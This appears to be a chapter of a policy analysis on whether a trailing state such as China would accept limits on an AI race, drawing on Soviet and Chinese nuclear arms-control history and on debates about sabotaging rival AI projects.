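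China's situation differs from Japan's in ways that make an attack less likely. A data centre can use its chips for years, whereas a ship burns its oil, and China makes some chips of its own. Unlike Japan, China is not losing ground to the United States in almost every respect. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so neither could expect the limited war that Tokyo had in mind. Washington also wanted Japan to give up a conquest, a much larger demand than a limit on armaments. The parallel would be closer if the United States tied an AI agreement to concessions over Taiwan.

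Japan's case shows that a government may find a worsening ratio intolerable and still prefer a desperate gamble to the deal on offer. A single case cannot show how often pressure fails, however. Russia was losing ground to Germany in the 1870s and 1880s and did not attack, while Germany feared Russia's growth in 1914 and went to war.

### Losses and risk

Prospect theory offers a psychological explanation for such gambles. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published it in 1979, proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. In one of their experiments, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble, although it lost 3,200 on average.

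In September 1941 Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of Japan's naval staff, compared his country to a steadily weakening patient whose only hope was a dangerous operation. A government that sees its position this way may turn down a safe but disappointing agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

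The prediction for China depends on which reference point its leaders use. If they measure themselves against parity, a freeze is a certain loss that racing might avoid, so the prediction is that they will race. If they measure themselves against their present position, they lose nothing by accepting a freeze and racing could leave them worse off, so the prediction is that they will sign. Nobody can observe which reference point they use, and an analyst who chooses one after the event can explain either decision.

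Most of the experiments also involved individuals making simple choices for modest or imaginary stakes, whereas governments decide through committees, over months, without knowing the odds. Japan's choice may not need a psychological explanation either. If its leaders thought their chances in a war were poor but would soon be zero, they could have made the same choice by calculation alone.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

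In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a trailing state can stop the leader without a treaty or a war. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by secretly tampering with a training run, move on to cyberattacks against data centres or power stations, and bomb the data centres if those failed. Since every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists.

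In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the comparison between mutual sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a government may not know when a rival's AI project has become dangerous, and the two sides have not agreed on what counts as dangerous. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay. Organski and Kugler found that even the losers of major wars returned to their prewar growth path in less than two decades, so a wrecked data centre is unlikely to hold back a rich country for long.

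If the threat did work, it would affect the leader's decision as well as the trailing state's. In the earlier worked example, a leader with a 90% chance of winning the race refused a deal because racing was worth about 0.76 to it and the limit was worth 0.57. Suppose its rival can now spoil a victory, and a spoiled race is worth nothing to either side. Racing becomes the worse choice for the leader once the chance of successful sabotage passes about 22%, and the trailing state still prefers the deal. Good saboteurs might therefore get a weak China a treaty it could not get otherwise, although the example leaves out retaliation.

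An open attack is riskier. Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over data centres, citing *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. But they also note, drawing on Copeland, that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a shift in the balance of power. A crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories could also turn into a war more easily during an AI race.

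Mueller, who also cites Burdette and Demelash, points out that the leading state might be the one to attack, if it has AGI and wants to preserve its advantage over its rivals. A trailing state that feared this would have another reason to want a limit, but also a reason to hide its data centres from inspectors.

James Fearon argues in the same collection as Mueller that AGI would not give either country much power to coerce the other. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at once, using a plan nobody could test beforehand. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop bombs agents had smuggled into port cities. If Beijing agrees with Fearon, it has less reason to attack American data centres or to make concessions for a treaty out of fear. Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government could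 attack over an imaginary threat to its nuclear forces, but the same false belief could also make it willing to negotiate.

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three groups: making them fail, threatening to punish them, and making peace more attractive. Threats of punishment work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. The leading state could make peace more attractive by letting its rival see what it was doing or by sharing some of its technology. The United States might therefore offer China terms because it feared what a desperate rival would do, even though China had little to offer in return.

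## The Soviet Union and nuclear limits before parity

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear weapons for about 25 years after 1945, and in that time each government proposed several limits to the other. The record shows how a trailing state responded to real proposals, which scenarios and models of an AI race cannot show.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would work inside member states, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was running, so it would keep its monopoly while the Soviet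 Union admitted inspectors and built no bombs of its own.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the steps in the opposite order. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations cabled home the terms, under which no state could use, make or keep atomic weapons and every state would destroy its stocks within three months. Only the United States had any stocks, so the cut would have fallen entirely on the leading state. The draft made no provision for inspectors. In a telegram that month, the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, called the proposal disingenuous, an attempt to win the moral lead and to obscure the basic issue of inspection.

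The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises papers from Stalin's files that help to explain what Moscow wanted. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the General Assembly in October that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries would get bombs too. Meanwhile, a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, had complained to Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose international inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council because the Soviet Union had a veto there.

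The plan's terms may not explain why Moscow rejected it, because Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before he heard any terms. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, Moscow would have refused any limit that stopped it from building a first weapon. Moscow also risked little by making its counter-proposal, because it could expect Washington to refuse. A trailing state can propose radical disarmament simply because it expects the leading state to reject it.

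The Soviet leadership also expected to catch up. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a June 1946 press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, reports Gromyko's argument that no country could keep the atomic secret indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### The freeze that Moscow refused in 1964

The Soviet Union took much longer to catch up in deliverable weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had about 5,100 and the Soviet Union about 300, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013). Most of the American weapons were bombs for aircraft, but both countries were beginning to rely on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched missiles.

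In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the two countries explore a freeze on the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles, meaning long-range bombers and missiles and the missiles meant to shoot them down. According to a declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which prepared the proposal, Soviet diplomats complained that the freeze would leave room for the Multilateral Force, a planned nuclear fleet to be run jointly by NATO countries, and asked why it left out shorter-range missiles. In August, when the Americans explained how they wanted to verify the freeze, the Soviets objected to the amount of inspection. Their ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted in private that something might be possible if Washington dropped its demand for inspections, but he made no counter-offer.

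ACDA's historian, Robert Lambert, concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American superiority. *The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1980s National Academies chapter, says Moscow gave this reason at the time, but Lambert's more detailed account lists only other objections. If inspection had been the real obstacle, a freeze without inspectors might have succeeded, and Washington came close to testing this three years later.

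American officials knew that the freeze suited them. ACDA had also wanted to offer a 30% cut in delivery vehicles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that this would benefit the United States. Equal percentage cuts preserve a ratio just as a freeze does, but they also require the weaker side to first declare how little it has. ACDA recognised that Moscow was unlikely to agree. Moscow gave a similar reason for rejecting a halt in producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, saying that it might reveal the size of Soviet stocks, which were much smaller than American ones. The Joint Chiefs warned that the gap would narrow after 1965, and that a halt might then no longer serve American interests.

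From 1962 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, proposed that the two countries destroy nearly all their delivery vehicles and keep only a small "nuclear umbrella" of missiles until disarmament was complete. He would not give figures until Washington accepted the principle, but American officials inferred that each side might keep fewer than 100, in comparable though not necessarily identical numbers. This roughly equal ceiling would have required the United States to destroy far more delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union would. Inspectors could have visited declared launch sites but not searched for hidden missiles. Washington rejected the proposal mainly because it would have ended American nuclear superiority and closed American bases abroad at the start of the process, before any international peacekeeping force existed.

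These exchanges closely fit Huntington's account of what stronger and weaker sides propose. They also show that both governments could propose limits for years without either having to accept one.

Moscow accepted some limits while it was behind. It signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, agreed not to station nuclear weapons in space, and worked with Washington on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. None of these prevented it from building more missiles. Khrushchev also suggested freezing or cutting military budgets, though an American official pointed out that the published Soviet military budget consisted of sixteen words and one sum. In April 1964 both governments announced that they would make less material for bombs, without inspection. Lambert doubted that the Soviet Union had kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors.

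### How the gap closed

The figures below are rounded Western estimates of the two forces in the middle of each year.

| Delivery vehicles | 1964 | 1969 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ICBMs | 830 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| Soviet ICBMs | 190 | 1,030 | 1,530 |
| US submarine missiles | 420 | 656 | 656 |
| Soviet submarine missiles | 110 | 200 | 500 |
| US long-range bombers | 630 | 560 | 455 |
| Soviet long-range bombers | 175 | 145 | 140 |
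| US total | 1,880 | 2,270 | 2,165 |
| Soviet total | 475 | 1,375 | 2,170 |
| Ratio, US to Soviet | 4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with about a quarter as many nuclear delivery vehicles as the United States. Moscow refused it and reached equality in eight years by adding an average of just over 200 a year.

American restraint made this easier. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations halved the planned Minuteman missile force, cancelled a new bomber and capped the number of ICBMs. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had come to think the United States needed only enough weapons to destroy the Soviet Union after absorbing an attack. In 1965 he said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. In Huntington's terms, McNamara thought Moscow had an absolute goal, but the build-up suggests its goal was relative.

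In 1965 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) estimated that a continued arms race would put the United States at a disadvantage within a few years, though the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission doubted it. If ACDA was right, a freeze would have favored the United States, so the Soviet Union had reason to wait.

### Whether Moscow was waiting for parity

The Soviet Union began to build missile defences in the mid-1960s, and President Johnson wanted an agreement before the United States did the same. In January 1967 the Soviet ambassador told Washington that the two governments could discuss defensive and offensive missiles together. The following month Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, confirmed that he was ready to exchange views. The Soviet Union then had at most about half as many ICBMs as the United States, so parity can't have been a condition for agreeing in principle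 to talk.

Gromyko then gave the American ambassador a statement that explains the Soviet view better than anything Moscow had said in 1964. He accused the United States of using "stability" as an excuse for preserving the present strategic situation. He argued that when one side built up its offensive missiles, the other had to strengthen its defences, which the first side then took as a reason to build more missiles. He proposed cutting offensive weapons to strictly limited numbers that gave both sides equal security, which was close to his umbrella proposal of 1962.

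Washington tried to meet the objection in March by telling Moscow that it did not want to "freeze an advantage to one or the other side", that it would also discuss reductions, and that each country could verify an agreement with its own intelligence. It had dropped the strict freeze and the inspectors, at least as an opening position. A US government account at the National Security Archive describes the offer as a "leveling-off" of missile launchers, with reductions possible later.

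Moscow did not reply. Kosygin met Johnson in June 1967 at Glassboro, New Jersey, but was not ready to discuss the subject. On 1 July 1968 the Soviet government agreed to talks. By then its ICBM force had grown to more than three-quarters the size of the American one, and many more silos were under construction. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

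American officials could not fully explain the delay, but in an account at the National Security Archive they mention considerable opposition to the talks inside the Soviet government, apparently centred on the military. In *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, the broadcaster Bill Downs linked the July 1968 announcement to a Soviet belief that the two forces were becoming equal. A year later, Time's *Arms Control* reported that Georgy Arbatov, one of Moscow's leading experts on the United States, no longer saw a significant gap between the two countries and thought this would make it easier to limit the arms race. Supporters of arms control in the Nixon administration had also concluded that Moscow had been building up to avoid negotiating from weakness.

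Arbatov's remark is useful evidence but not decisive, because he was speaking to foreigners and a Soviet official had every reason to tell them his country had caught up. Gromyko's statement was also a diplomatic message. Neither shows what Soviet leaders told one another.

Moscow was willing to discuss missiles while it was far behind. It agreed to formal talks in July 1968, when it was still clearly behind but could see that it was about to catch up in ICBMs. It signed a numerical limit only when Soviet and American forces were about equal overall. Its expectations therefore seem to have mattered as much as its position.

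### What SALT I froze

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of ICBM launchers on each side for five years, counting those already under construction. The freeze gave the United States 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, a Soviet advantage of roughly three to two. The Soviet Union also received a higher limit on submarine missiles, but could build up to it only by dismantling about 210 older launchers.

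The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had more than three times as many as the Soviet Union, and did not limit the number of warheads per missile. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy Minuteman III. According to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter from a book on the American official Paul Nitze, this missile carried three warheads that could hit separate targets, and McNamara's Pentagon had chosen it to overwhelm any Soviet defence. Replacing 550 older single-warhead missiles with the new type would add 1,100 warheads and no launchers. In 1972 the United States had about twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, which had not yet tested a missile of this kind.

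Each government could therefore claim that it was not behind. The agreement froze the Soviet Union's lead in launchers. It let the United States keep adding to its lead in warheads, but it also let the Soviet Union catch up. In 1973 the Soviets tested four new ICBMs, three of which carried multiple warheads.

This helps to explain why a country that was still rapidly adding launchers accepted a freeze on them. In the earlier worked example, such a state should refuse a freeze if nothing else matters. But Moscow already had more launchers than its rival, and the freeze left it free to compete in warheads, where it was behind. A freeze that also covered warheads would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage, roughly as a freeze in 1964 would have.

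By 1972 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in ICBM launchers and falling further behind, since it had no new missile programme and Congress would probably not have paid for one. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser who negotiated that year's agreement, told senators that it perpetuated nothing that did not already exist and that "could only have gotten worse" without it. He later wrote that the Soviets had been building 200 launchers a year, so the American sacrifice was only theoretical. Kissinger was defending his own agreement, and he overstated the Soviet sacrifice, because new submarine missiles could replace the old launchers. His reasoning still matches the earlier case for a freeze when the gap is widening, although the American lead in warheads and bombers also made the Soviet lead in launchers easier to accept.

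Many Americans found unequal limits hard to accept. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The two governments also disagreed about what to count. Soviet negotiators wanted to include American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and the Americans refused. In *Elusive Equality*, a history of the nuclear arms race in Europe, Vigil (2014) argues that conflicting definitions of equality kept the race going for years, although every government involved claimed to want equal terms.

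### Other explanations for the change

Satellites also made inspectors less necessary between 1964 and 1972, while the Soviet Union was reaching parity. Khrushchev had remarked as early as 1963 that both sides could photograph each other from space, and the American offer of March 1967 relied on that. If inspection had been the main obstacle, Moscow should have responded then, but it waited another fifteen months. Satellites made the agreement possible but do not explain its timing. They also influenced what it covered, because analysts could count silos in satellite photographs but not the warheads inside each missile. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs, who distrusted verification from a distance, had worried least about fixed land-based missiles.

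The Vietnam War may also have made Moscow reluctant, but it probably delayed the talks more than it affected what Moscow would sign. The US State Department's Office of the Historian describes relations as nearly frozen on the Soviet side for much of the two years after 1965. But Moscow had refused the proposed freeze in 1964, before the United States began its bombing campaign, and it kept negotiating over non-proliferation at the height of the war.

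The threat from China explains the timing better. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. Moscow was moving forces to that border, and better relations with the West made the move safer. Détente, the general easing of tension between the two blocs, also brought a non-aggression pact with West Germany and the prospect of trade. Kissinger linked these subjects, making progress on arms limits depend partly on Soviet help in ending the war in Vietnam.

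Cost is a weaker explanation. Soviet leaders had reason to save money, and Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that military spending took 25% to 30% of national income in some years. But the Soviet Union was still adding launchers when it signed the agreement, and it then spent heavily on better missiles. If Soviet leaders had signed mainly to save money, the agreement should have saved more.

American pressure may also have contributed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told McNamara that announcing an American missile defence would push Moscow towards an agreement if it wanted one. McNamara made the announcement in September 1967, and Moscow agreed to talks less than a year later. McGuire expects pressure to work on Beijing in a similar way. But the Soviet Union was gaining in offensive missiles at the time, and it was worried about a technology in which the United States was about to pull ahead. Pressure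 and approaching parity may both have influenced the negotiation, and a single case can't separate their effects.

The balance of forces explains the refusal in 1964 more simply than any of these other developments. The approach of parity probably partly explains the 1972 agreement, with China and détente helping to explain why Moscow was in a hurry.

### The same argument in reverse in 1982

Ten years after SALT I, the two governments reversed roles. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for a mutual, verifiable freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The campaign for a freeze had spread from town meetings in New England to most of the country, and 74% of Americans supported a freeze in an April poll. Kennedy and Hatfield assumed that US and Soviet nuclear forces were roughly equal.

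President Reagan disagreed, saying that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" that a freeze would make permanent, and that Moscow would then have little reason to accept reductions. In May the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for a freeze to begin as soon as new talks opened. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, replied that a freeze might tempt Moscow to try nuclear blackmail or even a first strike. As the National Academies recount, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution that August by 204 votes to 202. The House passed a heavily amended version the following year, but the Senate set the freeze aside. The Soviet Union took its own proposal to the United Nations in October 1983, and the General Assembly adopted it over American opposition.

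Reagan's objection was much the same as Gromyko's in 1967. He also expected his position to improve. During his election campaign he had argued that the Soviet economy was already stretched and could not keep up if the United States seriously rearmed.

Whether the United States was really behind depended, as in 1972, on which weapons people counted. Harold Brown, the previous defense secretary, thought that Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all the Minuteman silos in a surprise attack, while American missiles could not threaten Soviet silos to the same extent. But the United States also had submarines that no such attack could reach. Reagan and the freeze campaign counted differently, and Reagan based his decision on his own judgement of the balance. One would likewise need to know how Beijing judges the balance.

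A rival explanation is that American officials who wanted superiority would have rejected a freeze at parity too. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) traces American nuclear policy through a long contest between these officials and others who accepted parity. Those who wanted superiority regained influence from the mid-1970s, partly because the country was becoming more conservative and partly because new technology made missile defence look more promising. Brezhnev, meanwhile, risked little by proposing a freeze. It would have stopped the new American missiles due in Western Europe at the end of 1983, and if Washington refused, it would look like the obstacle to peace.

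### The equal ceiling that nobody offered

The Soviet Union in 1964 and the United States in 1982 each refused a freeze when they thought they were behind and expected to do better by building. The United States accepted one in 1972, when it was falling behind in launchers. These are only three decisions by two countries, but all three are consistent with states judging a freeze by whether their position would improve or worsen without it.

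The Soviet record before parity is much less useful for judging whether a trailing state would accept equal ceilings, because nobody offered the Soviet Union one while it was behind. The closest thing to an offer was a 1967 paper by Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, which proposed that both sides stop adding launchers. If Moscow then cut its submarine and shorter-range missiles to the American total of 656, the United States would reduce its ICBMs from 1,054 to whatever number the Soviet Union had or was building. The administration took no formal action on the paper, so there is no Soviet response to study.

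Gromyko's umbrella proposal suggests that Moscow might have liked equal numbers, but Washington never tested the offer. Reagan also preferred equality to a freeze. He supported a rival Senate resolution under which a freeze would come only after both sides had cut to "an equal and sharply reduced level of forces". Each government asked for reductions to a common level when it thought it was behind, and each time the other side preferred to keep what it had.

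Soviet leaders might not have been content with equal limits for long. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet aim had been military supremacy over any possible opponent, and that the build-up accelerated even after parity. He was criticising his predecessors, who might have described their aims differently, but the missile tests of 1973 support his account.

The Soviet Union could also build missiles in its own factories, and Washington had no way to stop it. Its refusal in 1964 is therefore good evidence about a trailing state that can close the gap by itself, but much weaker evidence about one that depends on equipment its rival can withhold, as China partly does for advanced chips.

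## China and nuclear limits while far behind

China has trailed the United States in nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964, and it still has about a sixth as many warheads. It has been behind for much longer than the Soviet Union, which reached parity in about 25 years, and for decades it made little effort to catch up. While behind, it has refused some nuclear limits, accepted others and proposed several of its own.

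### Refusals from 1963 to 1982

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could still test underground, but China had not yet tested a bomb and was not ready to test one underground. Beijing called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve the three countries' monopoly, and proposed that every state destroy all its nuclear weapons. Its suspicion had some basis, because during the negotiations the American envoy had sounded out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme.

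China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, when the United States had nearly 30,000 warheads. On the same day it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for a world summit to ban them. Like the Soviet proposal of 1946, the ban would have required the leading state to give up far more than the country proposing it.

China claimed what Huntington calls an absolute goal and did not try to match the American arsenal. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Nuclear weapons of China*, Mao Zedong thought nuclear weapons would not decide a war but that great powers could use them to frighten and coerce others. A country that mainly wants to resist coercion can make do with a small force.

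China also stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory. At a United Nations session on disarmament in 1982, it said it would limit its own forces only if the United States and the Soviet Union first stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. Each had more than 20,000 warheads, while China had about 200. That cut would have left the United States with over fifty times as many as China, so Beijing was not asking for parity.

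By the mid-1990s the American stockpile had fallen to less than half its 1982 size, but China still did not join talks on reductions. By then its diplomats had stopped asking for cuts of half and were calling for "drastic" cuts, without giving a figure. They could fairly argue that the other powers were still improving their weapons and that the United States had about fifty times as many as China. But China dropped the specific figure as the other side was approaching it, so the original condition is weak evidence of what Beijing would have accepted.

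### The test ban

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. The treaty recognises countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so China could join without giving up its arsenal. But it had to agree not to help other countries get the bomb. This was a real restriction, because Chinese aid had been instrumental to Pakistan's programme.

China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 is harder to explain, because China was accepting something close to a freeze on test data while very far behind. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so a ban left American designers with about 23 times as many tests to learn from, as well as better computers for simulating new ones.

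China secured what it needed before accepting the test ban. The United States stopped testing in 1992, but China carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the treaty. It announced a moratorium only after the last one. Its negotiators held out until June 1996 for an exception for "peaceful" explosions. They also helped make inspections harder to order, so that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each one.

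How much China gave up by accepting the test ban depends on how good its warheads already were, and specialists disagree about that. The National Institute for Public Policy, which generally takes a hawkish view of China, cites an estimate by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis that Chinese warheads weighed about 500 kg around 1990. The institute prefers the account of Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born researcher at Harvard, who concluded in a 2026 book that China had progressed much further. If Zhang is right, China gave up little. If its designs were cruder, it gave up the chance to make warheads small enough for several to fit easily on one missile.

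China may also have signed the test ban treaty out of concern for its reputation. Its tests had drawn protests from many developing countries, and Japan had suspended some of its aid to China. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Social States* (2008) that the treaty restricted China's relative power and that Beijing signed largely because it did not want to stand out as the country blocking it. If he is right, a trailing state may accept a limit that preserves its disadvantage when nearly everyone else is signing. An AI agreement between two governments would put less of this pressure on Beijing.

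The treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China says it has always observed its moratorium. Washington alleges that China has resumed testing, and officials from the two countries discussed the allegation quietly during 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If the allegation is true, China signed a limit while trailing and then broke it. Beijing still defends the ban in public. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the United Nations that the consensus against testing must not be challenged, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

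China rejected a limit on nuclear testing in 1963 and accepted one in 1996, though it was far behind both times. The 1963 limit would have kept it from getting a bomb, while by 1996 it had designs that it considered adequate. How much it still needed to test explains the difference better than how far behind it was.

China's acceptance of the test ban also conflicts with the earlier reasoning that a trailing state should prefer limits on quantity to limits on quality. The ban limits quality, and China has refused every limit on quantity. This makes sense for a small deterrent, because a few reliable designs are enough and a country can later build more warheads from them, as China has done.

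### The offer to join "the next day"

In 2019 the first Trump administration began pressing for a treaty with both Russia and China. According to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*, John Bolton, the national security adviser, complained that China could build up without limit while it stayed outside a treaty. President Trump said in May that the Chinese "very much would like to be a part of that deal". China's foreign ministry replied that China would not take part in any such negotiation. Wu (2019) put the stockpiles at about 290 warheads for China, 3,800 for the United States and 4,350 for Russia.

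On 8 July 2020 Fu Cong, who headed the ministry's arms control department, gave the best-known statement of China's terms. He said China would join "the next day" if the United States was ready to "come down to the Chinese level", but added that this was not going to happen (Associated Press, 2020). Coming down to that level would have meant a 92% cut in the American stockpile, on Wu's figures. The State Department nevertheless welcomed what it called Beijing's willingness to talk. Two days after Fu spoke, the ministry dismissed the three-way talks as a trick (Huang, 2020, *US 'trilateral negotiations' a 'political trick'*).

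Fu's offer set an equal ceiling at China's own level, which would have required China only to stop building. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said he did not expect the United States to cut to that level in the near future, "maybe not in my lifetime". The offer therefore gives little indication of whether Beijing would accept an equal ceiling at a level Washington might consider.

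Besides pointing to the difference in numbers, Fu objected that Washington wanted "a free hand in seeking military superiority" and was using China as an excuse to abandon New START, the US-Russian treaty due to expire in 2021 (China Daily, 2020). In 2021, Moscow and Washington extended the treaty to February 2026 without China. The extension doesn't show whether the Trump administration had been sincere, because a new president made the decision.

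### How fast the gap is closing

China's nuclear stockpile has roughly doubled since 2019. The latest estimates come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as reported in NDTV's *India Adds More Nuclear Warheads*. Breaking Defense (2025) gives higher totals for Russia and the United States because it also counts retired warheads.

| Country | Stockpile in 2019 | Stockpile in January 2026 | Total in 2025, including retired warheads |
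|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,350 | 4,400 | 5,459 |
| United States | 3,800 | 3,700 | 5,177 |
| China | 290 | 620 | About 600 |

The American nuclear advantage over China fell from about 13 to 1 to 6 to 1 in less than seven years. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) says China's arsenal is growing faster than any other nuclear state's. The United States and Russia also keep far more of their weapons ready to fire than China does. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says China may now occasionally mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

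Forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile vary widely, but many put it above 1,000 warheads by 2030. Reaching that number would require about 95 new warheads a year, and China added only 20 in 2025. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's finding that production had slowed, but also an American general who said that China had outpaced every earlier estimate. Even 1,500 warheads in 2035, the top of the range Breaking Defense cites, would be well under half the current American stockpile.

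China is behind in nuclear weapons but gaining, with parity a long way off. A freeze would stop it from gaining, which would be enough to explain why it refuses limits now. But it also refused limits in the 1980s and 1990s, when it was adding few warheads and did not expect the ratio to change much. Those earlier refusals fit better with a wish to keep other countries from deciding how many weapons it needed, or from finding out how few it had.

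### From suspended talks to the Shenzhen summit

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023. The Americans asked for more openness about China's forces and for steps to reduce risks. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. That same month it submitted a paper to a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting, again proposing a no-first-use treaty among the nuclear states. China was refusing talks on its own arsenal while proposing a limit that suited it better.

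*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published in November 2025, says that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable and irreversible. It says all nuclear states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". China says that it keeps its own forces at the minimum its security requires and will never enter a race over numbers. It also argues that openness about intentions matters most in practice, a position that suits a government that wants to keep its numbers private. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*, the white paper was the first official statement of Chinese nuclear policy since the country's rapid build-up became public.

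New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day a Chinese spokesman said that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" because its forces were on a totally different scale, according to TAG24's *China says it won't join nuclear talks "at this stage"*. Three weeks later Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, again called for a three-way agreement. China's foreign ministry called this unfair, irrational and impossible, in the translation in Sputnik's *US Push for China’s Nuclear Talks Involvement is Unfair and Unfeasible* (2026). Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026) reported that the ministry also accused Washington of using a supposed Chinese threat to justify its own military build-up in Asia. On 16 October the ministry repeated its refusal in almost the same words, according to 孟's *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026).

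On 19 November Xi Jinping met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, and the three governments promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits, negotiations on reductions or timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi repeated that all countries should eventually destroy their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association noticed that he left out the usual demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. China's ambassador had made that demand at the United Nations only five weeks earlier. The omission may be a concession, or Xi may have been avoiding an argument with his guests.

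That morning Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they agreed on condition that the United States cut 2,000 weapons. If the cut came from the active stockpile, the United States would have 1,700 warheads to China's 620, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage in return for a large American cut, a much smaller demand than Fu made in 2020. But Trump is unreliable on this subject. In 2019 he reported Chinese interest in a deal, and in August 2025 he predicted that China would be willing to denuclearise. China's foreign ministry contradicted him both times.

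### What China accepted and what it refused

| Limit | China's response | Effect on China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Refused | Would have blocked its first bomb |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Joined in 1992 | Kept its arsenal, but restricted its exports |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Signed, not ratified | Preserved America's lead in test data, but not in warheads |
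| Chemical weapons ban, in force since 1997 | Joined at the start | Same ban for everyone |
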